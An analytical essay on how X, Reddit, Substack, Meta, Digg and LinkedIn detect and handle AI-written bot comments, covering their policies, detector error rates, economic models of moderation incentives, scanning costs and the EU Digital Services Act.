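On 23 February, X also restricted its API. According to Cubbins, a reporter at PiunikaWeb, a program can now send a reply through the API only if the author of the original post has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. The limit covers every plan from Free to Pro, as well as pay-per-use access, but not Enterprise customers or apps that X classes as public utilities. Programs on any plan can still publish their own posts.

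X's developer documentation has the same rule, that the author must have "explicitly summoned" the account. X's *Developer Agreement* also requires X's advance approval for AI-generated replies and bars even approved bots from impersonating humans.

This is the simplest bot defence any of the platforms has described. X's server only has to check whether the author mentioned or quoted the account, and it can do so with certainty. The check works as well on an eight-word reply as on a long one, and it can't mistakenly block anyone who types a reply in the app.

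But the limit stops only programs that use the API. An operator can instead have software control a web browser or a phone, which looks to X like a person using the site. Cubbins predicted that scripts posting instant AI replies would "completely fail", yet in July X removed 42,000 accounts that were still automating replies with chatbots. The rules also don't stop a person from generating a hundred replies with a model and posting each one by hand.

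X followed the API change with mass suspensions. On 28 March, Bier said Japan had more reply spam than any other country because foreign groups were targeting it for money. Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) reports that a wave of suspensions began around 3 April and peaked on 5 April. Bier then said X was finding and suspending 208 bots a minute and that the rate was rising.

X's own figure of about 800 million suspensions for spam and manipulation in 2024 works out at roughly 1,500 a minute, far more than the April figure of 208 a minute. The April figure may count only reply bots, or only accounts that a particular filter caught, so we can't tell whether enforcement had become stricter. *80% of Crypto Is Bots* (Okoth, 2026) reports that X purged 1.7 million bots around the same time, which would take less than six days at 208 a minute.

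Okoth also reports that Bier thought no existing technology could fix spam replies to cryptocurrency accounts, where he said bots drive 80% of activity. X planned to lock accounts automatically when they posted about cryptocurrency for the first time. That measure uses a post's text only to identify its topic. It would interrupt real newcomers as well as bots, and an operator could get around it by buying accounts that have already discussed cryptocurrency.

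In May, Bier was promoting a campaign called "Iron Slopdome" against AI-generated reply spam, with two parts still to come. PiunikaWeb found complaints from long-standing users who said X had told them their posts looked like bot activity. It is unclear from the campaign's name or the complaints whether X was scoring the wording of posts or looking at how fast and how often people posted. In October X added the liveness check, which again tests for a person rather than a writing style.

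X has also been testing a "Made with AI" label, according to Cubbins. X's published figures on bots all count removals. The closest to an error figure is Bier's statement that X had reinstated 99% of the accounts its faulty filter flagged in March, which doesn't cover the filter's ordinary mistakes.

### Reddit

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the company's bot policy on 25 March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". The name tag is an [App] label for software that Reddit permits, such as a program that helps moderators. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that the label has appeared on account profiles since 31 March.

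Operators of covert bots won't register for a label, but once honest developers have registered, Reddit has less reason to assume that unlabelled automation is harmless. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, points out that a moderator who uses a script for repetitive work might still get the label even though a person writes all of that account's comments.

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, often before anyone sees what they post. It has been removing accounts on that scale for a long time, according to PPC Land, which corrected an article that had presented the removals as part of a new effort.

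For accounts that behave suspiciously, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is present, and it may restrict those that fail. Huffman said this would be rare. Reddit was considering several kinds of check:

- A passkey requires someone to do something physical, such as touching a fingerprint reader. It reveals nothing about who the person is, but it can't show that two accounts belong to different people. One operator could approve fifty accounts with fifty touches.
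- Biometric services such as World ID, from a company known for its eye-scanning "Orb", aim to show that each account has a different person behind it, without collecting a name.
- Government identity documents are Reddit's least preferred option, and it would use them only where the law requires it. Huffman named the United Kingdom and Australia.

In November, Reddit was still asking for proof of being human only from accounts it already suspected, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). The check therefore can't find bots that behave normally. The accounts in the Zurich experiment, which each posted about one comment a day, might never have triggered it.

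Reddit also wants to draw on its users' suspicions, including comments that accuse another account of being a bot. Readers notice things that software misses. But a group could accuse someone whose opinions it dislikes, and Huffman didn't describe safeguards against that in his post.

Huffman decided against a sitewide rule on AI-written text. He called it annoying but "part of how people will communicate in the future", and said Reddit's concern was whether a person was behind the account. Individual communities can ban it. In another interview, covered by Search Engine Journal, Huffman said that "the writing sucks" when people rely on AI, and compared the problem to calculators in maths lessons. He expects users to vote such posts down.

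Reddit said on 6 July that it was using language models to check posts and comments for covert marketing, in which companies plant favourable content so that chatbots will repeat it as real opinion. It uses the models to look for coordinated behaviour and "artificial hype", so they could catch human-written advertising and might miss bots that aren't selling anything.

Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) reports that each day in the first quarter of 2026, Reddit's automated systems caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments, blocked 23 million views of spam and cancelled nearly two million fake votes. The number of views must be an estimate, because nobody saw the blocked posts. Reddit caught fewer spam posts and comments each day than the 100,000 accounts it removed, which would make sense if it removes many accounts before they post.

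Fake votes matter because they determine which comments people see. Novaknown found them on sale for two cents each and estimates that about 40 cents' worth could raise a planted post's vote count into the range of posts that chatbots quote. At that price, the two million votes Reddit cancels each day would cost about $40,000.

Reddit also said that users were seeing 20% less spam, but reports differ on the comparison period. Engadget gives it as the previous three months, while The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives it as the same quarter a year earlier. The difference is large, because a 20% fall every quarter would add up to 59% over a year. Either way, the figure covers only the spam that Reddit can recognise. Reddit attributes its growing number of catches to better tools, not to a meaningful rise in spam.

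Reddit's removals have had some effect on marketers. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM helps brands get into chatbots' answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day, and that Reddit had since taken down some of those posts. Ahmed responded by continuing to publish new posts to replace the ones Reddit removes. Some of ReachLLM's customers have created their own communities, which they moderate themselves.

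Reddit's system depends heavily on volunteers. Moderators made more than 52% of all removals of posts and comments in the second half of 2025. This is a weak point because leaving AI text to the communities works only where the moderators want to remove it, and a brand that moderates its own community does not.

Reddit's July announcement also covered automated enforcement against hate and violence in all English text on the site, with less than five seconds between detection and action. If its models do process every English comment, Reddit already has the infrastructure to score comments for AI authorship, and its decision not to do so would have more to do with policy and accuracy than with computing capacity.

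### Substack and Quora

Substack leaves readers to decide whether to scan a text and how to interpret the result. In July 2026 it began letting them run Pangram's detector on posts and comments of more than 100 words to estimate how much of the text a model helped write.

A detector with a minimum text length works for long essays but is nearly useless against bot comments, because few comments are long enough to check. The minimum does protect people who write short comments from the detector's least reliable results.

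The feature led to a dispute with some of Substack's writers. They have more to lose than an occasional commenter because a reader can scan everything they have published. If a writer has published 500 posts without using AI, there is about a 5% chance that Pangram labels at least one of them as AI, at its claimed rate of one false positive in 10,000. However, an earlier version of Pangram labeled 1.4% to 2.8% of the old, human-written admissions essays "AI" or "mixed". At those rates, 7 to 14 of the 500 posts would get one of those labels.

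A writer has no good way to disprove such a result, and a second scan may only contradict the first, as it did for Freddie deBoer. Substack could help by publishing how often writers contest a result and how often they turn out to be right.

Quora reportedly screens submissions, but it isn't clear whether that includes comments as well as answers, or what happens to flagged text. By the end of the 2022 to 2024 detector study, nearly 39% of Quora answers were being flagged as AI, so any screening then in place let a lot of such text through.

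### Meta

Meta's clearest measures against undeclared AI content apply to images. In July 2026 it released an image generator, Muse Image, which puts an invisible watermark called Content Seal in every image it makes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the watermark survives cropping, resizing and screenshots, and that Meta plans to extend it to video. Content Seal doesn't help identify AI-written text comments.

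Facebook and Instagram also look for fake and automated accounts. OpenAI found work reports from Chinese operators who were planning around Facebook's search for coordinated accounts. One Reddit user said Instagram flagged her account as automated, and she lost it. She sent in videos of herself but didn't get the account back, and she found no person to appeal to. This is one unverified story, but users reported the same problem with X's appeals in March.

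None of these measures involves judging a comment's wording. Facebook might therefore run a text detector on a user's AI-written reply, check for automation or do nothing, and outsiders can't tell which.

### Digg

Digg is the only one of these sites to have blamed bots for a shutdown. The link-sharing site opened a new test version to the public in January 2026 and closed the app in March. 9to5Mac reported that visitors found a letter from the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, in its place.

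According to Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), spammers came to the site because Google still ranked links from Digg highly. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and "industry-standard external vendors", but "none of it was enough". Mezzell wrote that a community site loses its foundation when people can't trust its votes and comments.

The letter doesn't name the vendors or say whether any sold text detectors, so Digg's failure isn't evidence that text detection fails. A new site also has less history to judge accounts by. Anyone who joined after the public opening had at most about two months of activity when the app closed, whereas LinkedIn and Reddit have years of history for many of their users.

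Bots may not have been the main cause either. The same letter says Digg had underestimated how attached people are to the communities they already use. The Daily Dot quotes a post from the company's X account that doesn't mention bots and says "we just haven't found the right product-market fit yet". A company that has failed to attract enough users has some reason to emphasise a cause outside its control. The two problems could also have made each other worse, since bots fill a small site faster and real people then have less reason to stay.

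### Which platforms check the wording of comments?

The table lists what each platform is known to use against bot comments. The figures come from the companies themselves.

| Platform | Evidence used | Penalty | Published figures | Text detection on comments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Generic wording, automation | Less reach; account restrictions for automation tools | 94% in early tests; 40% fewer views of slop | Yes |
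| Substack | AI-like wording, when a reader asks | Reader sees an estimate | None known | Yes, above 100 words |
| Reddit | Suspicious behaviour, signs of covert marketing, human checks | Removal or restriction | 100,000 accounts and 25,000 posts and comments a day | For spam, not for AI authorship |
| X | Automation, linked accounts, human checks | Suspension | 208 bots a minute in April; 42,000 accounts in July | Unclear |
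| Meta | Fake and automated accounts | Loss of the account | None known | Unclear |
| Quora | Reported screening of submissions | Unclear | None known | Unclear |
| Digg, until March 2026 | Its own tools and outside vendors | Bans | Tens of thousands of accounts | Unclear |

LinkedIn is the only platform here that openly penalises comments for generic, AI-like wording. Substack has a true AI-text detector, but it runs only when a reader asks and skips nearly all comments because they are too short. Reddit and X rely mainly on behaviour and human checks, though X may also score wording without saying so. Too little is public about Meta, Quora and Digg to say whether they have used text detection on comments. None of the published figures is a false-positive rate.

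## Does a platform profit from leaving bot comments up?

Critics often suspect that platforms profit from bots. Bots add to the user numbers and activity that platforms use to sell advertising and impress investors. They can also make real people more active. Some people thanked the LinkedIn account that praised their posts about A/B testing. They had presumably come back to the site to read its comments and seen some advertising there.

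The argument that platforms don't profit from bot comments is that bots never buy anything, so advertisers don't want to pay to reach them. Real people may also read less, and eventually leave, if the replies under every post are bland and automated.

It is hard for a platform to know whether bot replies earn more from ads than they lose by driving users away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bot reply in five brings the person it answered back to the site, where they see three ads worth half a cent each. The average reply then earns 0.3 cents. Suppose also that 20 people read each reply and that a user is worth $40 a year. Leaving the replies up loses money if more than about one reading in 270,000 drives someone away for a year. The platform sees the advertising income the same day, but it could only detect such a small loss of users by hiding suspected bot replies from a large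 group of users for many months.

### A model in which doing nothing pays best

*Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts* (Huang and Liu, accepted by *Management Science* in 2024) presents a mathematical model of a platform where influencers can buy fake followers. In the model, an influencer is either good or bad. Some consumers know which, while the rest judge by the influencer's existing follower count, so a bad influencer may buy fake followers to look like a good one. Advertisers pay to reach the influencer's real followers, and the platform takes a share.

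The platform can put effort into fighting fake accounts. This raises the price of a fake account, but it also burdens real users:

price of a fake account = p₀ + d ÷ (1 − τ)

cost to a real user = c₀ + c₁ × (1 − τ) × d

- d is the platform's effort, such as running detection software or asking users to prove that they are human.
- τ (tau) is the quality of the platform's technology, from 0 up to almost 1.
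- p₀ is what a fake account would cost if the platform did nothing.
- c₀ is the value of the time a real user spends following the influencer.
- c₁ sets how much the platform's effort bothers real users, for example through extra checks or wrongful flags.

In one of their illustrations, Huang and Liu set p₀ at 1, c₀ at 0.01, c₁ at 0.2 and τ at 0.5. An effort of 1 then raises the price of a fake account from 1 to 3 and the cost to a real user from 0.01 to 0.11. If τ were 0.75, the same effort would raise the price to 5 and the cost to only 0.06. A higher τ represents better technology, comparable to a detector that catches more AI text with fewer false positives.

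A platform that cares only about profit still chooses zero effort. When fake accounts are cheap, the bad influencer buys enough of them to match the good one, and consumers who can't tell the two apart treat every influencer as average. More of these consumers follow influencers than would if they could tell the difference. In the model, the share who follow an influencer is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of following to the quality they expect. Suppose good influencers have a quality of 20 and bad ones 5, both are equally common, and following costs 2. Consumers who can't tell them apart expect a quality of 12.5, and 84% follow. If they could tell, 90% would follow the good influencers and 60% the bad ones, an average of 75%.

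In the model, advertisers pay only for the real followers they expect to reach, so the platform profits from fake accounts only indirectly, through the real people those accounts mislead.

If the platform also gives some weight to its users' interests, it may make just enough effort to prevent a bad influencer from deceiving them. That effort is never more than users would want, and sometimes less. Better technology can then help both the platform and its users. It makes no difference to a platform that cares only about profit, because that platform doesn't use any.

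More effort against fake accounts can increase their number. Extra checks put off a bad influencer's real followers more than a good one's, so the bad influencer has to buy more fake followers to keep up. Huang and Liu therefore advise platforms not to judge their efforts by the number of fake accounts. The removal counts that X and Reddit publish are an even weaker guide, since they also rise when more bots arrive.

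Huang and Liu's model is about purchased followers, not comments. They say it can be extended to bought likes and comments, which also make an influencer look popular. But people who post on LinkedIn or X usually haven't bought the bot replies under their posts, and other readers have to scroll past those replies. Fake accounts in the model mislead people but don't annoy them. Huang and Liu expect platforms to have stronger reasons to act against fakes that harm users directly, so the zero-effort result may not hold for bot comments.

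### Advertising and subscriptions

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, compare two platforms that earn their money differently:

advertising revenue = ζ × number of users

subscription revenue = p × number of users who pay the fee p

The market sets ζ (zeta), the amount advertisers pay per user, so an advertising-funded platform wants as many users as possible. A subscription platform sets its own price p and may earn more from fewer users who each pay more.

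The model covers extreme content, such as hate speech, and doesn't include bots. Every user has a place on a scale from mild to extreme and dislikes posts more extreme than their own. The platform picks a cut-off and removes everything above it, and the users who wrote those posts leave.

Removing extreme posts can greatly increase an advertising-funded platform's audience. In one example, Liu and colleagues set the most that a user can enjoy other people's posts at 0.25 and the most that a user can enjoy posting at 0.2. Their formulas then imply that an advertising-funded platform that removes nothing attracts 47% of potential users, because the milder ones stay away. If it removes the most extreme 29% of posts, it loses the people who wrote them, but everyone else joins, so it has 71%. A subscription platform would remove the most extreme 59% and charge the remaining 41% of people a fee.

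This supports the argument that spoiled conversations cost a platform money. However, Liu and colleagues also find that an advertising-funded platform can earn more with a slightly inaccurate filter than with a perfect one, even if the perfect one is free. Their filter removes unwanted posts with probability ½ + k and acceptable ones with probability ½ − k, so with k at 0.4 it removes 90% of unwanted posts and 10% of acceptable ones. The inaccurate filter can be more profitable because some of the people whose posts slip through will stay on the site and see ads, but only if users don't much mind losing a post. A subscription platform always gains from accuracy, because it can charge more for a better site.

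That reasoning applies poorly to bots. The extreme users in the model are people, and advertisers will pay to reach them. A bot that the filter misses adds nobody to the audience, so it brings in ad revenue only if the platform can charge for ads that only software loads. The reasoning fits AI-assisted comments better. The sales manager who pastes in ChatGPT's congratulations does see ads, and may visit less often if the comments keep disappearing. An advertising-funded platform would then want to detect bots accurately but be lenient with people who use AI, which is close to Reddit's policy.

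Liu and colleagues also checked their model against 103 platforms, paying people online to read and grade each one's moderation policy. Only two platforms did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Among the rest, advertising-funded platforms tended to have looser policies, as the model predicts. Liu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it covers written policies, which may differ from what the platforms enforced.

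### What Twitter's 2018 purge cost

According to *Twitter’s Huge Purge of Fake Accounts* (Morris, 2018), Twitter (now X) suspended 70 million accounts in May and June 2018, when about 85% of its revenue came from advertisers. The suspensions tested how investors and advertisers would react.

Twitter (2018) told shareholders on 27 July that it had 335 million monthly users, one million fewer than in the previous quarter, and that it expected to lose several million more. Fox Business' *Twitter plunges as company moves to purge fake accounts* reported that the shares fell more than 20% in their worst day since February 2014.

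Twitter's user count fell by far less than the number of accounts it suspended. Twitter had not counted many of those accounts as monthly users, because they had been inactive for more than a month or it had caught them at sign-up. It estimated that the clean-up, its decisions about text-message services and new European privacy rules had together reduced its monthly users by a little over three million. Even if the clean-up caused all of that loss, only about one in 20 suspended accounts had been counted as a user.

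We can't tell how much of Twitter's fall came from the purge, because there was other bad news that day. Fortune's *Twitter Shares Plunge as Company Predicts Decline in Users* (2018) reports that Twitter forecast a quarterly profit, on its preferred measure, of at most $235 million, when analysts had expected $268 million. The shares had also risen 79% since the start of the year, which left more room for a drop. The day before, Facebook's shares had dropped nearly 19% after it warned about slower growth and the cost of protecting privacy, according to the Deccan Chronicle.

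Advertisers didn't seem to mind Twitter's clean-up. The company's advertising revenue was 23% higher than a year earlier, and its executives said the clean-up had not reduced revenue. The football World Cup contributed only about $30 million, roughly a fifth of the year's increase in total revenue. VentureBeat reported that Twitter's revenue reached a record $909 million in the last quarter of 2018, although its monthly users had fallen to 321 million by then.

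Real users also seemed to benefit. Their spam reports fell from about 25,000 a day in March to 17,000 in May, and Twitter had 11% more daily users than a year earlier. Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, told analysts that user numbers improved when people had less blocking and muting to do, Digiday reported. Twitter was changing other parts of the service at the same time, so the purge may not explain the growth.

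Twitter then replaced monthly users in its reporting with "monetizable daily active users", meaning people who use the service on a given day and can be shown ads (Fortune, 2019). Forrester was sceptical in its *Social Media Q4 Earnings Roundup*, noting that the monthly figure had been falling while the new one rose. But the change also gave Twitter less reason to keep bots, because a company that leaves them out of its headline figure can remove them without appearing to shrink.

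X may face the same pressure again. SpaceX, which now owns it, filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* quotes a warning in the filing that X's account totals may include active fake, spam or bot accounts. According to Social Media Today, the filing lists about 550 million X users in March 2026, up from 520 million in December. Investors and advertisers cannot check how many of these users are people.

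### How X paid for replies

X is the clearest case of a platform encouraging spam, though it did so by paying its users. From 2023 it gave creators a share of its advertising revenue, based on how many verified users saw ads in the replies to their posts. In October 2024 it began paying them for engagement from subscribers to its Premium service (Peters, 2024, *X will pay its Premium users to engage with each other*). Under both systems, creators could earn more when their posts drew more replies.

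In January 2026, X stopped counting replies toward payments and began to pay only for views in Premium users' home feeds. Nikita Bier, its head of product, said that "about half of reply spam" had come from people who used groups on the messaging app Telegram to game the payments. PPC Land (2026) reports no data behind that estimate. Some of those people may also have typed their own replies, so his estimate doesn't show that the payments caused half of all bot comments.

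Ending payments for replies didn't solve the problem, because X can't stop other companies from paying for an audience. Most of the chatbot accounts that X removed in July were building a following so that AI companies would pay them for promotion.

X kept tightening the rules. In April it cut payments to accounts that repost other people's material, because clickbait was "flooding the timeline" and hurting the growth of new authors, according to eMarketer's *X cuts aggregator payouts to curb spam and reward original creators*. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) points out that X was punishing behaviour that its own scheme had made profitable. The replacement for revenue sharing pays only for original work and requires 500,000 home-feed views from verified users in 90 days (The Next Web, *X shuts down revenue sharing on September 7*), which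 is a hard target for a new bot account.

These changes suggest that X came to see spam as bad for its business, but it had also made some money from spammers. Creators had to subscribe to Premium to receive payments, including those who gamed the scheme.

We can't tell from X's overall revenue whether bots help or hurt it. Twitter earned $4.51 billion from advertising in 2021, according to Techdirt. X earned $2.3 billion in 2023, $1.7 billion in 2024 and $1.8 billion in 2025, according to a summary of the SpaceX filing by Ground News (2026). Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* links the 2024 fall to X's volatile relationship with the advertising industry. Any effect of bots would be hard to separate from the effect of a dispute that large.

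X depends less on advertising than Twitter did. Fortune reported that subscriptions and data licensing brought in $91 million in February 2025, 30% more than a year earlier, while advertising revenue grew by 4%. At that rate, subscriptions and licensing would bring in about $1.1 billion a year, compared with $1.8 billion from ads. Liu and colleagues' model would predict that X now has more to gain from accurate moderation, and X did become much more active against bots in 2026. But fewer than 1% of its users subscribe to Premium, so most people who see its bot comments aren't paying subscribers.

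### Where other platforms' money comes from

Reddit earns most of its money from advertising, but it also sells AI companies access to its conversations for training models. In the filing for its 2024 stock-market listing, it reported data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. It expected them to bring in at least $66 million in 2024, about 8% of its 2023 revenue.

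The companies that license Reddit's data want text written by people, so bots threaten its licensing income and give it a commercial reason to remove them. But a comment that a person pasted from ChatGPT is as useless to those buyers as one posted by a bot, and Reddit has decided against a sitewide rule on AI-written text. If data licensing were driving its policy, we would expect Reddit to screen for both. It may not do so because buyers can't tell AI-written text from human text, or because the income is too small to outweigh the risk of annoying the users who see its ads.

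LinkedIn earns money from recruiters, member subscriptions and advertising. Recruiters pay to find people with real knowledge, and AI-written comments make that knowledge easier to fake. But LinkedIn has also promoted AI writing tools to its members, and has since withdrawn one of them. Ryan Roslansky, then its chief executive, told Bloomberg in June 2025 that the AI writing suggestions were less popular than expected. He thought members feared being called out in front of their professional contacts for using AI. LinkedIn therefore gave up little when it turned against generic AI text in 2026. It may also have some reason to keep such text, since AI writing was associated with greater engagement in the study of 872,469 LinkedIn posts.

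Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising and has gone furthest in promoting AI content. In September 2025 it launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated short videos, and in October Mark Zuckerberg told investors that AI would add another huge body of content to its apps. It released an image generator, Muse Image, in July 2026. Meta has also posted bot comments itself. Its assistant answered neglected questions in Facebook groups, so the company evidently thought an automated reply could be better than none. But Meta controls its assistant and can label it, so these comments don't show that the company welcomes other people's covert bots.

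Scam ads are a related case in which Meta has weighed revenue against enforcement. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta estimated that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Meta called that estimate rough and overly inclusive. The company banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher ad prices to suspected advertisers below that threshold.

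Under the earlier calculation of which penalties can tolerate mistakes, a 95% requirement treats one wrongful ban as 19 times as harmful as one correct ban is useful. A cautious company could choose that figure to protect honest advertisers, but it also protects the company's income. The documents can't show that Meta profits from bot comments, because scam advertisers pay Meta directly and bot commenters don't. They do show that Meta knew roughly how much money stricter enforcement could put at risk.

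Substack takes 10% of writers' subscription revenue, so it loses money when readers cancel, as they may if they suspect a newsletter is machine-written. It also loses money if a wrongly accused writer leaves, and writers can take their mailing lists with them. This may explain why Substack lets readers run a detector but doesn't punish anyone based on the result.

### Does the revenue model predict strictness?

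The table compares how each platform earns money with how it treats bots and people who write with AI.

| Platform | Main income | Bots | People who write with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising | Removes fake and automated accounts | No known penalty for text |
| Reddit | Advertising, some data licensing | Removes them or asks for proof of a person | Leaves it to each community |
| X | Advertising, then subscriptions and data | Suspends them | Allows it if a person posts |
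| LinkedIn | Recruiters, subscriptions, advertising | Blocks automation tools | Reduces the reach of generic text |
| Substack | A share of readers' subscriptions | Little public information | Lets readers check longer texts |

Every platform whose bot policy is known acts against bots, regardless of how the platform makes its money. The platforms differ mainly in how they treat people who write with AI. Meta and Reddit, which rely most on advertising, have no sitewide penalty for AI-written text, while LinkedIn, which has the most varied income, has one. This fits the idea that an ad-funded platform doesn't want to drive away anyone who sees ads.

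Several cases don't fit. Substack depends on paying readers but doesn't penalize anyone for AI-written text. Snapchat and YouTube depend heavily on advertising, yet The Next Web reports that Snapchat has banned AI-generated videos from recommendations in Spotlight, its short-video feed, and that YouTube has cut payments for AI-generated content. Those measures concern videos, which cost more to store and show than comments do. Twitter suspended 70 million accounts in two months when it depended far more on advertising than X does now.

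Substack fits Liu and colleagues' model, which predicts that subscription platforms will be either the strictest or the most relaxed. In a summary of their work for general readers, Yildirim, Zhang and Liu name the social networks Gab and MeWe as relaxed examples. But a prediction that allows both extremes is hard to test on five platforms. The model also treats moderation as a single choice about content, so it cannot represent a platform like Reddit, which is strict about who posts but relaxed about what they write.

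A company can also change its policy faster than its sources of income. Between October 2024 and September 2026, X paid for engagement, then stopped paying for replies, then ended the whole scheme, while advertising remained its largest source of revenue. Bier said X stopped paying for replies because people were gaming the payments. By then X had been paying for replies for more than two years, and its own pricing had caused at least some of the spam.

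## What reasons other than profit hold platforms back, and what does the law require?

Advertising income may explain why Reddit and X are lenient with people who write with AI, but not why they would forgo text detectors against bots, since both companies remove bots in large numbers. Perhaps labeling a comment "AI-written" doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules, or scanning costs too much, or other evidence works better. Platforms may also be scoring comments without telling anyone.

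### Rules that allow AI-written comments

Reddit lets people post AI-written text, and X allows it if a person does the posting, so a detector can correctly label a comment as AI-written without showing that its author broke the site's rules. In the earlier example, four in five AI-written comments came from people rather than bots.

Some Reddit communities have stricter rules than the site as a whole. Willison quotes the Zurich researchers' admission that their experiment on r/changemyview "broke the community rules against AI-generated comments". A researcher had reviewed each comment, so the accounts would have passed a check that a person was present, but correctly identifying the text as AI-generated would have justified removing the comments. Reddit could offer a detector to the moderators of such communities without changing its sitewide policy.

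LinkedIn lets members use AI to help them write, but *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that new classifiers now mark comments with suspected AI wording as less valuable, so they appear lower in the default "most relevant" order. LinkedIn also says it will notify authors only about comments they are likely to care about, so a bot's praise should bring fewer authors back to the site.

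Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer, said in November that views of "slop comments" had fallen by more than 20% in testing and that everyone would get the change soon. If the fall was close to 20%, those comments still got about 80% of their previous views. LinkedIn's own classifier decides which comments count as slop.

Rules that allow AI writing are a good reason not to delete a comment or suspend an account based on a text score alone, and a weaker reason not to down-rank the comment. They don't justify ignoring the score when deciding whether an account is a bot, because Reddit and X both act against undeclared bots.

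### The price of scanning every comment

In June 2026, Pangram listed an API price of 5 cents per scan of up to 1,000 words. Adi's *Pangram pricing in 2026* (2026) explains that version 4 kept the price but cut the limit to 100 words per scan. Most comments cost the same under either limit, because Pangram charges at least one unit per text (*Inference API* documentation). A 60-word comment costs 5 cents, or 4 cents with the batch discount that Hackceleration's *How much does Pangram cost?* lists.

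Suppose a platform receives 100 million comments a day, each 60 words long, which is long enough for Pangram to score. The table compares Pangram with a cheaper rival, whose price comes from AI or Not's *AI Detection Pricing*, and with a small model that the platform runs itself. The speed and rental price in the last row are assumptions.

| Option | Price | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
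| Pangram, list price | 5 cents per comment | $5 million | $1.8 billion |
| Pangram, batch price | 4 cents per comment | $4 million | $1.5 billion |
| AI or Not | $5 per million words | $30,000 | $11 million |
| In-house model | $2 an hour for a processor that scores 1,000 comments a second | $56 | $20,000 |

At list price, Pangram would cost about as much in a year as X earned from advertising in 2025. That is far more than the $160,000 a day implied by Jabarian and Imas's 2025 figure of 0.16 cents per short text. Their figure matches a rate of 5 cents per 1,000 words applied to a text of about 32 words, which ignores the minimum charge.

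No large platform would pay the list price. Pangram's cheapest paid plan costs $20 a month and lets subscribers automatically scan social media posts without using credits. Someone who scrolls past 300 posts a day would pay about 0.2 cents per post, so Pangram's cost is probably well below 5 cents per post. Capacity might be a problem, though. Cui's analysis of GPTZero's extension covered 43 million posts, which is less than half a day's comments on the imaginary platform.

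Even if the assumed speed were 100 times too fast, the computing to run a model in-house would cost only $5,600 a day. The classifier that Trokhymovych and colleagues released is small enough to run this way, though it is probably less accurate than the best commercial detectors on text from new models. Five engineers at $400,000 a year each would cost $2 million a year, a hundred times the computing bill in the table.

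Human review would cost even more. If the detector flagged 2% of the comments and a moderator spent 30 seconds on each, review would take about 16,700 hours a day, which would cost $250,000 at $15 an hour. A platform can avoid most of this cost by down-ranking flagged comments instead of deleting them, because more mistakes are acceptable in down-ranking. Price could therefore stop a small site that has to buy its detector, but it is a poor explanation for why LinkedIn, Reddit or X hold back.

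### Evidence that doesn't depend on the wording

Platforms can often find bots without reading their comments. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Reddit looks at signals such as how quickly an account posts. If such signals catch most bots, fewer remain, and a larger share of a text detector's flags will be wrong.

Suppose 100,000 of a platform's 10 million accounts are bots, and an account-level text detector catches 62% of bots while wrongly flagging 1% of people, the rates calculated earlier for a weak detector with 20 comments per account. Used alone, it would flag 62,000 bots and 99,000 people, so 39% of the flagged accounts would be bots. If behavioural signals had already removed 80,000 of the bots, it would flag 12,400 bots and still 99,000 people, and the share would fall to 11%.

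The same detector would be much more useful on accounts that already look suspicious. If behavioural signals left 50,000 doubtful accounts, 10,000 of them bots, it would flag 6,200 bots and 400 people, so 94% of the flagged accounts would be bots. A platform with good behavioural data therefore has a sound reason not to screen everyone's text, but it could still use text scores to settle doubtful cases.

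Checking that a person is present is not a complete substitute either. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit was starting with passkeys and Apple's Face ID. Both show only that someone was there when the check ran, so an operator can pass it and then let the software resume posting.

Some bots get past these defences, including the chatbot accounts that X removed in July. The Zurich accounts would probably also have passed a presence check, because people controlled them, but their long comments would have given a text detector ample text to analyse.

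### Scores that a platform may keep to itself

A detector is harder to evade when it is secret, so a platform that uses one has good reason not to disclose it. Even LinkedIn gave little detail about how it defines or detects slop when it announced its crackdown, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*. LinkedIn had already tested its new comment classifiers and measured their effect on views before Srinivasan announced them in November.

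X and Reddit may be doing the same. If X used text scores as one input to its suspensions, users would see the same vague notices about inauthentic behaviour that they see now. A company's silence is therefore poor evidence of whether it uses a detector.

Outsiders could test for hidden scoring by having volunteers add pairs of comments to their own posts, one written by a person and one by a model, and record which the platform ranked higher. The two comments would be equally long and come from similar accounts. If wording made no difference, the AI comment would rank higher in about half of the pairs. With 400 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a count outside 180 to 220, so a count of 160 would be strong evidence that wording affected ranking. The human comments would have to be as bland as the AI ones, because the platform might be penalising bland writing rather than AI writing.

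### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include LinkedIn, which had 56.5 million active users there in the first half of 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn increases push against inauthentic activity*). Each year, these platforms must assess the risks their services pose to matters such as elections, public debate and fundamental rights. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

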